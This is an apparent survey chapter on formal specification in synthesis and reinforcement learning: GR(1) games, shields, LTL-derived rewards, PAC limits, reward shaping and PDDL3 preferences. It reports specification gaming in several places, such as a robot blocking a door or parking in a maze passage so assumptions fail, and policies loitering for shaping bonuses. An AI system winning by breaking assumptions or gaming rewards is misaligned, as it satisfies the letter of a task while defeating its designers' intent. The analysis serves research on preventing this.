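Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, give the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that must visit every room infinitely often, provided that every door opens infinitely often. Here aᵢ means that door i is open, and gⱼ means that the robot is in room j.

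### Winning by breaking the assumptions

The robot can satisfy this specification by standing next to one door and blocking it forever. That door then never opens, so one assumption is false and the implication is true even though the robot cleans nothing. The synthesis program correctly proves that this strategy satisfies the formula. This is specification gaming and an extreme case of vacuous satisfaction. It can happen even when the labels are correct and the model is perfect, because the specification expresses a promise as "if … then" and the robot can make the "if" part false.

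Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare the strategy to a football coach who promises to win a match as long as none of the coach's players gets injured. If the match is going badly, the coach can keep the promise by injuring a player. They also give an example in LTL, where r is a request from the environment and g is a grant by the system:

(G F r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g).

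The operator W ("weak until") is like U, except that ¬r may also hold forever if g never holds. The specification assumes that the environment makes infinitely many requests and that it never repeats a request before a grant. The system is supposed to grant each request at the next step. However, it can win without granting anything, because the environment can then make only one request without breaking the second assumption, and so has to break the first.

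Synthesis tools produce such strategies in practice. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with a robot and a moving obstacle in a maze of six cells. The robot had to keep visiting two opposite corners, on the assumption that the obstacle would keep visiting the other two. Both had to pass through the same two middle cells. The robot could have waited for the obstacle to pass and then taken its turn, but the GR(1) tool slugs found a different strategy. Once the obstacle had moved to the upper half, the robot drove to the obstacle's lower corner and stayed there for good. If the obstacle hesitated at the start, the robot parked in the middle passage instead. Either way, the obstacle could no longer keep visiting both its corners, so the assumption failed and the robot no longer had to visit its own.

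### Remedies that change the meaning of success

Bloem and colleagues set four aims for a synthesised system. It should meet its guarantees when the assumptions hold, do as well as possible when they fail, keep trying when success isn't certain, and let the environment meet its assumptions where possible. A specification that says only that the assumptions imply the guarantees secures just the first aim. For example, if an air-traffic system has to work for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals and 100 planes arrive at once, the implication is true from then on whatever the system does, so it may stop serving planes altogether.

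Their survey covers several remedies, which address different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reading of GR(1): the system loses if it breaks a safety guarantee before the environment breaks a safety assumption | Breaking a safety guarantee now in order to make an assumption fail later | The system can withhold something that it owes only "eventually" |
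| Checking beforehand that the environment can meet its assumptions whatever the system does | All strategies that force an assumption to fail | Many reasonable specifications fail the check |
| Robust synthesis: small violations of the assumptions may cause only small violations of the guarantees | Giving up after one violation | The system may do no better than the worst case requires |
| Best-effort strategies: no other strategy does at least as well against every environment and better against some | Giving up when success isn't certain | A broken assumption still counts as success |
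| Assume-guarantee synthesis: two components meet both specifications together, and each tolerates any replacement of the other that meets its own | A component that makes the other fail | There may be no solution, even if some pair of components would work together |
| Rational synthesis: the program also proposes strategies for the other components, which they have no reason to abandon | Strategies that fail once the others act in their own interest | The guarantee may fail if another component behaves differently |

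In the request example, a system that never grants anything loses under the strict reading if the guarantee is G(r → X g), because it violates the guarantee one step after the first request, before the environment has broken any safety assumption. If the guarantee is G(r → F g) instead, no finite run violates it, and the system can still win by never granting anything.

Computing a better strategy doesn't always take more computation. Bloem and colleagues report a result by Damm and Finkbeiner that, for a single system, a program can find a dominant strategy or show that none exists in doubly exponential time, the same complexity class as for an ordinary winning strategy. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other against every environment. Bloem and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 2014 that no approach met all four aims.

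### Leaving the environment able to meet its assumptions

Majumdar and colleagues kept the GR(1) formula but required the strategy to be non-conflicting, meaning that after every finite history the strategy allows, the environment still has some way to meet all its assumptions. This condition rules out parking in the middle passage forever but allows waiting for the obstacle to pass.

A designer can't get the same effect by adding a clause to the formula. Suppose a caretaker never tries to open a certain door. In one run the robot has secretly jammed it, and in another the robot hasn't touched it. If no proposition records the jam, both runs can have the same trace, although the caretaker could have opened the door only in the second. A proposition for the jam would separate these runs, but Majumdar and colleagues prove that no formula about single traces can express being non-conflicting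 in general, because it depends on what the environment could have done as well as on what it did.

The standard algorithm treats a state as winning if, from there, the system can either force progress towards its next goal or prevent an assumption from ever coming true. The new algorithm lets the system wait only in states from which some sequence of moves by both sides still leads to progress. If the system could meet its goals while some assumption fails, the algorithm also adds that assumption to the goals. With |Q| game states, m assumptions and n goals, it takes on the order of |Q|² · m · n operations on sets of states. Ordinary GR(1) synthesis is also quadratic in |Q| for fixed m and n.

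In practice the new algorithm was slower. These are some of the results for the original maze and two larger versions. The standard strategy blocked the obstacle every time:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

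Much of the difference in size arises because blocking is simple. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle jump over the robot, which made blocking impossible, the standard strategy for the 3 × 20 maze grew to 3,926 states, compared with 6,000 for the new one. This suggests that a designer who prefers small strategies, perhaps because they are easier to inspect, will tend to pick ones that cheat by blocking the obstacle.

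The guarantee also assumes that the environment can use any option the system leaves open. In the maze, the robot may leave the obstacle only one way to reach its corner. If the obstacle first has to go back and recharge its battery, and the model doesn't include the battery, the robot's strategy blocks the obstacle even though it is non-conflicting in the model.

### Adapting when some assumptions fail

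A non-conflicting vacuum robot no longer blocks doors. But if one door stays locked forever, the implication from assumptions to guarantees is true even if the robot stops cleaning. Krishna and colleagues want the robot to clean every room it can still reach. An earlier method computes strategies that meet as many guarantees as possible, but combining it directly with the non-conflicting condition takes doubly exponential time in the number of assumptions and guarantees.

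The method does part of the work before the robot starts and the rest while it runs. Beforehand, a program computes one strategy for each subset of the doors. Each strategy never blocks a door from opening, and it covers as many rooms as possible if only the doors in its subset keep opening. Ten doors would need 1,024 strategies, so the computation still grows exponentially with the number of doors, but no longer doubly exponentially.

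While the robot runs, a monitor estimates which doors will keep opening. No finite observation can settle this, because a door that has long been shut may still open later, so the monitor keeps a score w between 0 and 1 for each door. Whenever the door is open, w returns to 1 and the door's decay rate α shrinks to λα. At every other step, w shrinks to (1 − α)w. In the experiments, α started at 0.5 and λ was 0.9. A door that has never opened then has a score of about 0.001 after ten steps. A door that has been open on 20 steps and then stays shut for ten still has a score of about 0.53, because its decay rate has fallen to about 0.06. The robot turns the scores into probabilities for the subsets and draws a strategy from its library at each step.

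Krishna and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the robot settles on the strategy for the doors that actually keep opening. The proof assumes that which doors keep opening doesn't depend on what the robot does, provided it blocks none of them, and that each of these doors opens at bounded intervals. The first assumption fails in an office where people shut their doors because the robot is noisy. The robot's later behaviour can count as optimal under the theorem even if it made irreversible mistakes before learning which doors open. For example, it may have driven down a ramp that it can't climb and lost access to the rooms upstairs for good.

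Their prototype, Grace, was faster than the direct combination on 8 of 12 benchmarks. On one of these, Grace took 46 minutes, while the direct combination hadn't finished after an hour, the time limit. In simulation, the probability of using the right strategy took 72 to 274 steps on average, depending on the benchmark, to rise above 99 percent and stay there. But the games had at most 54 states and three assumptions, and the simulated environments eventually behaved as the theorem requires. The tests therefore don't show how well the method would work with ten doors or with people who react to the robot.

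### Shielding

Sometimes a designer wants to enforce only the safety part of a formula and leave the agent free in everything else. A shield does this by blocking actions. For G ¬vase, a program can compute one as follows:

1. It starts with all states in which the vase is intact.
2. It removes every state in which each available action has some chance of leading outside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes.
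3. In each remaining state, it permits only those actions whose possible outcomes all lie within the set.

Suppose a robot in the short corridor may hit the vase whichever way it moves. The program removes the corridor states in step 2, so the shield blocks the turn into the corridor at the junction, where the robot can still avoid the danger by taking the long route. If step 2 also removes the starting state, no policy is completely safe, and the designer has to accept some risk or change the building.

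Krishna and colleagues use the same idea. They delete all moves that lead out of the region where the robot can still win the original game, so the robot cannot make such a move however it switches between the strategies in the library.

A shield works with any agent, including one that is still learning or has a badly chosen reward. But it doesn't make the agent do anything useful, so the agent still needs a planner or a reward to satisfy F office. Krishna and colleagues mention work by Anand and colleagues on liveness shields, which probabilistically nudge a system towards its target states.

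The guarantee also holds only for the model and labels that the program used. If somebody moves the vase into the long route and nobody updates the model, the shield will let the robot drive into it. If the position sensor reports the corridor as the junction, the shield will block the wrong actions. No proposition refers to the lamp, so the shield does not protect it. An agent that earns more reward for faster deliveries will look for the quickest permitted route, which the shield may permit only because of such an error.

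## Learning a policy when the environment is unknown

A robot in a new building does not know how easily the vase tips over or how often people block the corridor. Without these probabilities, no program can compute the best policy in advance. The robot can still track its progress on the formula, because the automaton needs only the labels of the states the robot visits. Most learning methods therefore run the automaton alongside the environment, give a reward when it reaches an accepting state, and use a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to learn the policy. If that reward doesn't match the formula, the robot can maximise it and still violate the formula more often than necessary.

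### Rewards from an automaton

One of the first methods to do this for all of LTL comes from Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*. The learner stores the current automaton state q next to the environment state s. After each action it observes the new state, reads its label and moves the automaton, so it travels through the product MDP without ever building it. The learning algorithm is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the discounted return from taking action a in the pair x = (s, q). After each step with reward r and next pair x′, it corrects the estimate:

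Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + μ [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a) ],

where the learning rate μ determines how far one experience moves the estimate.

The reward comes from the automaton's acceptance rule. Take the endless delivery task

G F coffee ∧ G F office ∧ G ¬vase.

The automaton can have one set of accepting states for coffee and one for the office, and it accepts a run that visits both sets infinitely often. If every visit to either set earned a reward, the robot would again hover at the coffee machine. Hasanbeig and colleagues avoid this by keeping a list of the sets that the run still has to visit, which they call the accepting frontier. Visiting a set on the list earns a reward and removes that set. When the last set is removed, all the others return to the list.

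| Event | List before | Reward | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | coffee, office | 1 | office |
| coffee again | office | 0 | office |
| office | office | 1 | coffee |
| coffee | coffee | 1 | office |
| vase breaks | office | 0 | no further rewards |

The learner must be able to tell from x what is on the list, because the same visit earns a reward of 1 or 0 depending on the list. Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that the automaton state determines the list for the automata they use. If a designer uses a smaller automaton that doesn't record whether coffee or the office came last, the list must be added to the state.

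For formulas such as F G office, the robot also has to learn when to make the limit-deterministic automaton's guess. If it guesses too early and then leaves the office, it receives no more reward in that episode. It then starts again from the initial state, and over many episodes it learns when guessing leads to more reward.

### When the best reward gives the best policy

Hasanbeig and colleagues state that the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest satisfaction probability, under these conditions:

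- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- At least one policy satisfies the formula with a probability above zero.
- Q-learning converges, which requires the robot to keep trying every action in every pair (s, q) and the learning rate to meet some mild conditions.
- The discount factor is "properly tuned".

When the state space is continuous, as on most physical robots, the method uses neural networks and the proof no longer applies. If no policy can satisfy the formula, the method learns one that visits as many of the accepting sets as possible, which may not be the sets the designer would have chosen.

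The condition on the discount factor is the difficult one. The proof relies on a run inside an accepting end component collecting rewards forever, while any other run collects only finitely many. In the proof, a policy's return equals the probability of reaching such a component multiplied by a factor M. If M is the same for every policy, ranking policies by return gives the same order as ranking them by that probability. But with ordinary discounting, M depends on how quickly a policy reaches the component.

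### How discounting changes the choice

Suppose the office robot earns a single reward of 1 for making a delivery without breaking the vase. Policy A takes a long, safe route and always succeeds after 10 steps. Policy B takes a shortcut and succeeds after 2 steps with probability 0.5, but otherwise breaks the vase. A's value is γ¹⁰ and B's is 0.5 γ².

| Discount factor | Value of A | Value of B | Learner chooses |
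|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.405 | B |
| 0.917 | 0.420 | 0.420 | either |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.490 | A |

At γ = 0.9 the learner picks the policy that breaks the vase half the time, although the formula, the labels and the learning algorithm are all correct. The formula has no deadline, but discounting makes later success worth less, and here a delay of eight steps lowers the expected return more than halving the chance of success does.

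The values are equal when γ⁸ = 0.5. If the safe route took 100 steps longer than the short cut, γ would have to exceed about 0.9931 for the safe route to have the higher value, and for 1,000 extra steps about 0.9993. As in the first section's choice between waiting and gambling, no discount factor is high enough for every environment. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves the general result. For the goal "eventually b", it constructs a four-state environment in which every discounted reward machine gives the wrong optimal policy for some transition probabilities. The proof also holds if the reward may depend on the entire history.

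### Repairing the reward

One response is to set the discount factor γ close to 1. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) uses a reward whose expected return approaches the satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1. Alur and colleagues explain that, for methods of this kind, each combination of environment and formula has a threshold for γ above which the optimal policy is correct. The threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so in practice designers choose a value close to 1 and hope it is high enough.

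Geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, changes the logic instead. Each temporal operator expires with a fixed probability at every step, so F office means that the robot must reach the office before the operator expires. If the operator survives each step with probability 0.9, A succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 and B with probability 0.405. These are the same as the discounted values, but B is now the right answer because the designer has asked for speed. The change also makes prohibitions less strict. If "always" expires with probability 0.01 per step, a policy with a one-in-ten-thousand risk to the vase at each step satisfies G ¬vase with probability of about 0.99, whereas under LTL the probability is 0. This may well be closer to what an office manager wants, but it is a different specification, and someone has to choose the expiry rates.

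Eventual discounting, as Voloshin and colleagues called it in 2023, keeps the meaning of LTL and applies the discount only when the automaton visits an accepting state. Hasanbeig and colleagues had already mentioned a similar rule as one way of tuning their discount factor. Steps between visits cost nothing, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.5, whatever γ is. For endless tasks an error remains. If the rewards are scaled so that infinitely many visits are worth 1, then n visits are worth 1 − γⁿ, and a run that eventually fails still earns something. On the short route from the previous section, where each round breaks the vase with probability 0.1, the satisfaction probability is 0, but with γ = 0.99 the expected return is

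0.01 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083.

A learner would choose this over a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.05. The error disappears as γ approaches 1, but again the designer doesn't know how close to 1 it must be.

Another option is to maximise the average reward per step, with no discounting. A single reward for visiting the office does not affect the long-run average, but a reward machine can record the visit and give a reward of 1 at every step afterwards. The long-run average is then 1 for a successful run and 0 for any other, so its expected value is the satisfaction probability. For G ¬vase, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the vase breaks.

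The approach is harder to apply to goals that must recur. Suppose policy C reaches, with probability 0.9, a place where *coffee* is true at every step, and otherwise gets stuck. Policy D always gets coffee, but only once every 100 steps. D satisfies G F coffee with probability 1, and C satisfies it with probability 0.9. But under a reward machine that gives 1 per coffee, C averages 0.9 per step and D averages 0.01. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only propositions rewards this formula correctly in every environment.

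They also describe a method by Hahn and colleagues that modifies the learner's environment. After each visit to an accepting state, the simulation moves to an artificial final state with a small probability 1 − λ, and the learner maximises the probability of reaching this final state. A run with infinitely many visits reaches it with probability 1, and a run with n visits reaches it with probability 1 − λⁿ. If λ = γ, these values equal those under eventual discounting, so the same error remains, and the safe value of λ again depends on the unknown probabilities.

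In 2021, Alur and colleagues left open whether any translation to rewards could work without knowledge of the environment. In 2024, Le and colleagues showed that any LTL formula can be translated this way, into a reward machine for which a policy that maximizes average reward is also optimal for the formula. They also showed that a learner can find the optimal policy in the limit by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems, but this doesn't give a designer a way to know when to stop training.

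### What a finite amount of experience can guarantee

The usual standard for a learner is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ. After N steps of experience, the learner must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. N may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. It must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

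Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run settle whether the run satisfies the formula. "Coffee now and at the next step" is finitary, but F office and G ¬vase are not.

Their counterexample for F h consists of two environments. In both, the robot starts in state g and has two actions. In the first environment, action a₁ leads to the goal h with probability p and action a₂ leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise the robot stays in g. In the second environment, the two actions are swapped. Always taking the right action reaches h with probability 1, and always taking the wrong one never does. Until the robot has left g at least once, its experience is the same in both environments,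 so it can only guess which action is right. The chance that it has left g within N steps is at most

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p equal to one in a million, that is about 0.001 after 1,000 steps. For any N there is a p small enough to make it negligible. From this Yang and colleagues derive the bound

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the robot needs at least 161 steps if p = 0.01, at least 1,609 if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Even a simulator that lets the learner try any action in any state does not help.

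The argument extends to every formula that is not finitary, because for each one, some pattern can repeat for any length of time and a later event can still reverse the verdict. For G ¬vase, the pattern is the vase staying whole at every step. The robot waits in the corridor. One action eventually leads it to a safe room and the other eventually breaks the vase, but nothing happens for a long time under either.

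A deadline removes the problem, because any transition too rare for the robot to notice is then also too rare to matter much. If the robot has only 100 steps and p is one in a million, neither action reaches h with a probability above about 0.0001, so a wrong guess lowers the probability of reaching h by at most about that amount. For finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues reduce the task to maximising a reward over a fixed number of steps, for which a PAC algorithm already exists.

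They also tested several published algorithms on the two-environment example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 steps. As p decreased, the algorithms needed more steps to find a nearly optimal policy 90 percent of the time. The theorem concerns the worst case, so an algorithm may still learn quickly in an ordinary building, but its user can't tell from the training data alone whether the building is ordinary.

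Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas, and they trace the difficulty to a lack of robustness. A version of their example with the vase illustrates this. In the corridor, the robot can stay, which never breaks the vase, or move on, which always does. Staying forever satisfies G ¬vase with probability 1, and moving on satisfies it with probability 0. In a slightly different environment, staying breaks the vase with probability one in a million at each step, and moving on leads to permanent safety with probability one in a million. Staying forever now breaks the vase with probability 1, so the best policy is to move on at once. A learner with an almost perfect estimate of the first environment could therefore choose the worst policy for it.

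Discounted rewards do not have this problem, since small errors in the estimated probabilities cause only small losses. Alur and colleagues prove that this robustness cannot be transferred to LTL. They consider conversions that may show the learner a modified environment, as long as each step in it uses at most one step in the real environment. No such conversion turns every nearly optimal policy for a robust objective, such as a discounted reward, into a nearly optimal policy for the safety formula.

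Guarantees become possible if the designer supplies extra knowledge. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that has a PAC guarantee if the designer states the smallest transition probability in the environment. If this probability is at least 0.001, for example, the learner can calculate how long to explore before it has probably seen every transition. Another 2014 algorithm, by Fu and Topcu, requires an input for how long the environment takes to settle into a steady state. In a 2024 algorithm by Perez and colleagues, the number of samples depends on how quickly a run of the policy shows the recurring behaviour that the formula requires. On a physical robot, the designer has to estimate these quantities, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is too optimistic.

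The remaining option is to accept a weaker guarantee. An algorithm by Ashok and colleagues runs for a set time, then returns a policy and the tolerance ε it has established. That tolerance may be 1, which makes the guarantee empty, but the user can see this from the returned value.

### What reward shaping changes

Even with a suitable reward, the robot may wander for a long time before it earns any. Reward shaping adds rewards for partial progress. Bozkurt and colleagues warn that heuristic additions can change the objective and misdirect exploration.

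Ng, Harada and Russell described a safe form in 1999, potential-based shaping. The designer gives every pair x = (s, q) a number Φ(x), the potential, and the robot receives the additional reward

γ Φ(x′) − Φ(x)

when it moves from x to x′. Over an endless run the additions cancel, apart from −Φ(x₀), which is the same for every policy. So the optimal policies stay the same.

For the delivery task, let Φ be 0.5 while the robot has fetched the coffee but not delivered it, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, picking up the coffee adds 0.495 to the reward. Each further step before the delivery subtracts 0.005, and the delivery itself subtracts 0.5 from its reward of 1. If the robot never delivers the coffee, the discounted sum of the per-step penalties exactly cancels the pickup bonus. The robot gains nothing overall, but the early bonus helps the learner discover the first half of the task.

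This works in training only if the designer sets Φ to 0 at the end of every episode. Suppose every episode stops after 200 steps and Φ stays at 0.5 for a robot that is still holding its coffee. The robot keeps part of its bonus, so it is again rewarded for loitering with the cup.

Potential-based shaping also preserves only the optimal policy of the reward it is added to. So at γ = 0.9, taking the shortcut that breaks the vase half the time is still the best policy after shaping, and the robot will probably learn it sooner.

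Bozkurt and colleagues speed up learning in another way. In their setting, a proposition is true when some measured quantity exceeds zero, and they replace this sharp test with a probability that rises smoothly around the threshold. The automaton then occupies several states at once with different probabilities, and the reward changes slightly with every small change in the robot's movement. With a simulator that can compute derivatives, the learner can find which direction to adjust each action. In experiments on simulated robots, this method achieved up to twice the return of methods that used the sharp rewards.

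As with the quantitative monitors for LTLf, a robot just short of the office gets some credit for reaching it. Here, though, the difference between the smooth and sharp returns has a bound that the designer can tighten. Bozkurt and colleagues also write that LTL "inherently prevents mismatches" between intended and learned behaviour. Their theorem supports only the narrower claim that the reward matches the formula as γ approaches 1. The formula may not match the intention, and a robot trained this way would still knock over the lamp.

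### One policy for many formulas

The methods above train a new policy for each formula. Much recent work instead trains one policy on many formulas, then applies it to new ones without further training. DeepLTL (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) splits a formula into a sequence of subgoals, each with something to reach and something to avoid. For the office formula, these would be "reach the coffee machine without breaking the vase" and "reach the office without breaking the vase". A neural network encodes the whole sequence, and the policy chooses actions based on that encoding and its observations.

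In *SpecRLBench*, Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) compared five such methods in 19 variants of simulated environments. In Letter, an agent moves on a grid of letters. In Zone, a wheeled or legged robot drives among coloured regions. In Arm, a robot arm with seven joints reaches into coloured regions in space. A typical task is to reach blue or magenta and then yellow, while always avoiding green. The regions or letters change places in every episode. They tested each method with five random seeds and 100 runs per seed. The table gives the percentage of runs that satisfied the formula, first for formulas of the kind used in training and then for unfamiliar ones, which often had longer sequences.

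| Method | Letter | Zone | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action (2021) | 59 → 1 | 58 → 4 | 37 → 0 |
| GCRL-LTL (2023) | 76 → 66 | 85 → 63 | 90 → 82 |
| RAD-embeddings (2024) | 91 → 79 | 92 → 69 | 96 → 75 |
| DeepLTL (2025) | 83 → 70 | 84 → 71 | 98 → 95 |
| GenZ-LTL (2025) | 98 → 94 | 98 → 96 | 100 → 100 |

LTL2Action encodes the entire remaining formula, so an unfamiliar formula gives the policy an unfamiliar input. GenZ-LTL gives the policy only the current subgoal, so a long formula becomes a series of steps the policy has already learned. GenZ-LTL also treats avoidance as a hard constraint, while GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL rely on a threshold that may not suit every formula. On unfamiliar formulas in Zone, DeepLTL entered a forbidden region in 13 percent of runs and GenZ-LTL in 1 percent. The same group produced GenZ-LTL and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful.

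The gap widens on endless tasks. When the robot had to keep returning to two regions in Zone and avoid the others, it entered a forbidden region in 46 percent of runs with GCRL-LTL, 34 percent with DeepLTL and 4 percent with GenZ-LTL. Guo and colleagues count visits to accepting states on these tasks instead of reporting success rates, because no finite run can show that a robot will keep returning forever.

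They also tried three of the methods on teams of robots, using policies trained on single robots. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 69 to 80 percent of runs, depending on the type of task, and DeepLTL in 51 to 63 percent. They ignored collisions between robots in these tests.

These figures measure how well a policy follows a formula when the labels are correct. The benchmark supplies the true propositions at every step, and its coloured regions have little ambiguity. A score of 100 percent on Arm is therefore little evidence of how well a policy would control a robot that has to recognise a full cup through a camera.

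### Learning without an automaton

Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, avoid using the automaton, which can be too large to build. One neural network, the predictor, takes the history so far and estimates the probability that the current policy will still satisfy the specification. A second network, the actor, chooses the next action from the current state and the internal features the predictor uses for its estimate. The two networks train in turn on new runs, each labelled as a success or a failure.

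A robot with coffee has a different chance of success from a robot without it, so a good predictor must keep track of whether the robot has fetched the coffee. Brozovich and colleagues prove that the predictor's features can replace the automaton state if, in any given environment state, different automaton states lead to clearly different success probabilities and the predictor's errors are small compared with those differences. These assumptions are hard to satisfy early in training. If the robot almost never delivers anything, its chance of success is close to zero with or without the coffee, so distinguishing the two cases does little to improve the predictions.

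The theory also counts a run as successful if the hidden automaton reaches an accepting state at any step. For the office formula, a robot that delivers the coffee and then breaks the vase would count as successful, although it violates G ¬vase.

Brozovich and colleagues tested their method on a simulated four-legged robot and in grid worlds. They report better results than automaton-based methods such as CyclER, which gives extra rewards for progress through the automaton. Their method also performed well on a task that no finite automaton can represent, which was to do one thing any number of times and then another the same number of times.

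To make rare successes count for more, the actor's training replaces each run's reward R with exp(βR), where β is a positive constant, and then rescales the results within each batch. If R is always 0 or 1, the rescaling cancels the effect. But if R counts completed rounds, the exponential can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy completes ten rounds in half of its runs and none in the others, while another always completes six. The second has the higher mean reward, 6 rather than 5. With β = 1, the mean of exp(R) is about 11,000 for the first policy and about 400 for the second, so training pushes the robot towards the first policy, even though it fails half the time.

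## Stating preferences among goals that cannot all be met

If the vase is already broken when the office robot starts work, no run satisfies the office formula φ, so φ gives no reason to prefer a delivery to staying on the charger. The same happens if two clauses conflict. In either case, the designer still prefers some plans to others, but φ doesn't express those preferences.

Preference-based planning accommodates those views by dividing the specification into hard requirements, which every plan must meet, and temporal preferences about how the run unfolds, which a plan may violate for a penalty. The methods in this section assume that the outcome of every action is known in advance. A plan is then a fixed sequence of actions with exactly one trace, which either satisfies or violates each preference. The next section covers the additional methods needed for uncertain outcomes.

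*Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming* (Son and Pontelli, 2005) illustrates the difference between a goal and a preference with a traveller who has to reach the airport and would rather take a taxi than drive. If no taxi is available, a goal that requires one cannot be met, but a traveller who only prefers one can drive. Preferences also help choose among plans when there are too many. A trip with three legs and ten means of transport for each leg has 1,000 possible plans, including walking the whole way.

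### PDDL3: a price for each violation

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the standard language of the International Planning Competition. For the 2006 competition, Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, added temporal operators that apply to the finite trace of a plan. These are the main ones:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| always p | p holds at every step |
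| sometime p | p holds at some step |
| at end p | p holds at the last step |
| at-most-once p | p holds during at most one unbroken stretch |
| sometime-after p q | whenever p holds, q holds then or later |
| sometime-before p q | whenever p holds, q has held at an earlier step |
| within t p | p holds at some step no later than time t |
| always-within t p q | whenever p holds, q holds at most t time units later |

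To keep the language manageable for competitors, Gerevini and Long did not allow temporal operators to be nested, so a designer cannot write F(coffee ∧ F office) directly. The nearest equivalent combines "sometime coffee" with "sometime-after coffee office", but this also rejects a robot that delivers one cup and then picks up another without delivering it. The order of the arguments is also easy to misread, since "sometime-before office coffee" requires the coffee to come first.

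The paper's LTL translation of at-most-once p, G(p → (p U G ¬p)), contains a mistake. On a finite trace, this formula is false if p still holds at the last step, so a robot that enters the office once and stays there violates it, even though it satisfies the paper's definition of at-most-once. Replacing U with the weak until, W, fixes the translation.

The designer can turn any of these conditions into a preference and give it a name, as in

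(preference p1 (always (not vase))).

A plan remains valid whether or not it satisfies p1. The preference affects how the plan is scored only through the expression *is-violated*, which counts the violated preferences with a given name. The designer multiplies each count by a weight, adds the results to other quantities such as time or fuel, and has the planner minimise the total. PDDL3 does not measure degrees of violation, so missing a deadline by a second adds the same penalty as missing it by an hour.

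The placement of "for all" in a preference determines what counts as one violation. Suppose ten tourists should each visit Paris at some point. If "for all tourists" is inside the preference, a plan that leaves out one tourist receives the same penalty as a plan that leaves out all ten. If it is outside, each tourist has a separate preference, and the penalty grows with the number left out.

In a longer example, a worker must finish three jobs and would also like to review a paper, get home early, and take a coffee break, preferably when everyone else does. A plan's total penalty is 5 for every hour, 4 for missing the shared break, 2 for taking no break at all, and 1 for not reviewing the paper.

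| Plan | Hours | Preferences violated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs only | 4 | all three | 20 + 7 = 27 |
| Jobs, review, break alone | 6 | sociable break | 30 + 4 = 34 |
| Jobs, review, break with the others | 8 | none | 40 |

The plan that satisfies every preference ranks last. Gerevini and Long intended getting home to matter more than the sociable break or the review. The weights also imply that all three preferences together are worth 84 minutes, which the worker may not have meant.

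### Ranked preferences: PP and LPP

Son and Pontelli's language, PP, does not use weights. Its simplest expressions are basic desires, which are temporal formulas that may also refer to actions, such as "never call a taxi". An atomic preference orders basic desires. For example, *time* ◁ *cost* compares two plans by *time* first and uses *cost* only to break a tie. General preferences combine atomic ones. Under Ψ₁ & Ψ₂, one plan is better than another only if it is better on both Ψ₁ and Ψ₂. For example, *comfort* & *cost* does not rank two plans if one is more comfortable and the other is cheaper.

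Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011), in *Specifying and computing preferred plans*, describe LPP, a language based on PP that they first published in 2006. They wanted any two plans to be comparable, and they wanted users to be able to state how much worse one alternative is than another. Their example is Claire, who has to end up at home and no longer hungry. LPP has four layers:

1. A basic desire, which LPP calls a trajectory property formula, is either satisfied (weight 0) or not (weight 1). An example is always(at home).
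2. An atomic preference lists alternatives from best to worst and gives each a value, as in *spaghetti* [0] ≫ *pizza* [0.4] ≫ *crêpes* [0.5]. A plan receives the value of the first alternative it satisfies, or 1 if it satisfies none.
3. A general preference can add a condition, as in *can cook* : (*cook* ∧ always(at home)), which says that if Claire has the ingredients for something she can make, she would like to stay in and cook it. It can also combine preferences with &, which takes the larger (worse) of their weights, or with |, which takes the smaller.
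4. An aggregated preference compares plans on several general preferences at once. For example, lex(*food*, *waiting*) compares them by *food* and uses *waiting* only to break ties.

Here *food* is the atomic preference in the second layer, and *waiting* is takeaway [0] ≫ cooking without leaving home [0.2] ≫ a restaurant [0.7] ≫ cooking after a trip to the shop [0.9]. Bienvenu and colleagues evaluate four plans:

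| Plan | *food* | *waiting* | *food* & *waiting* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook crêpes at home | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Buy ingredients, cook spaghetti | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Eat spaghetti at a restaurant | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Order pizza | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

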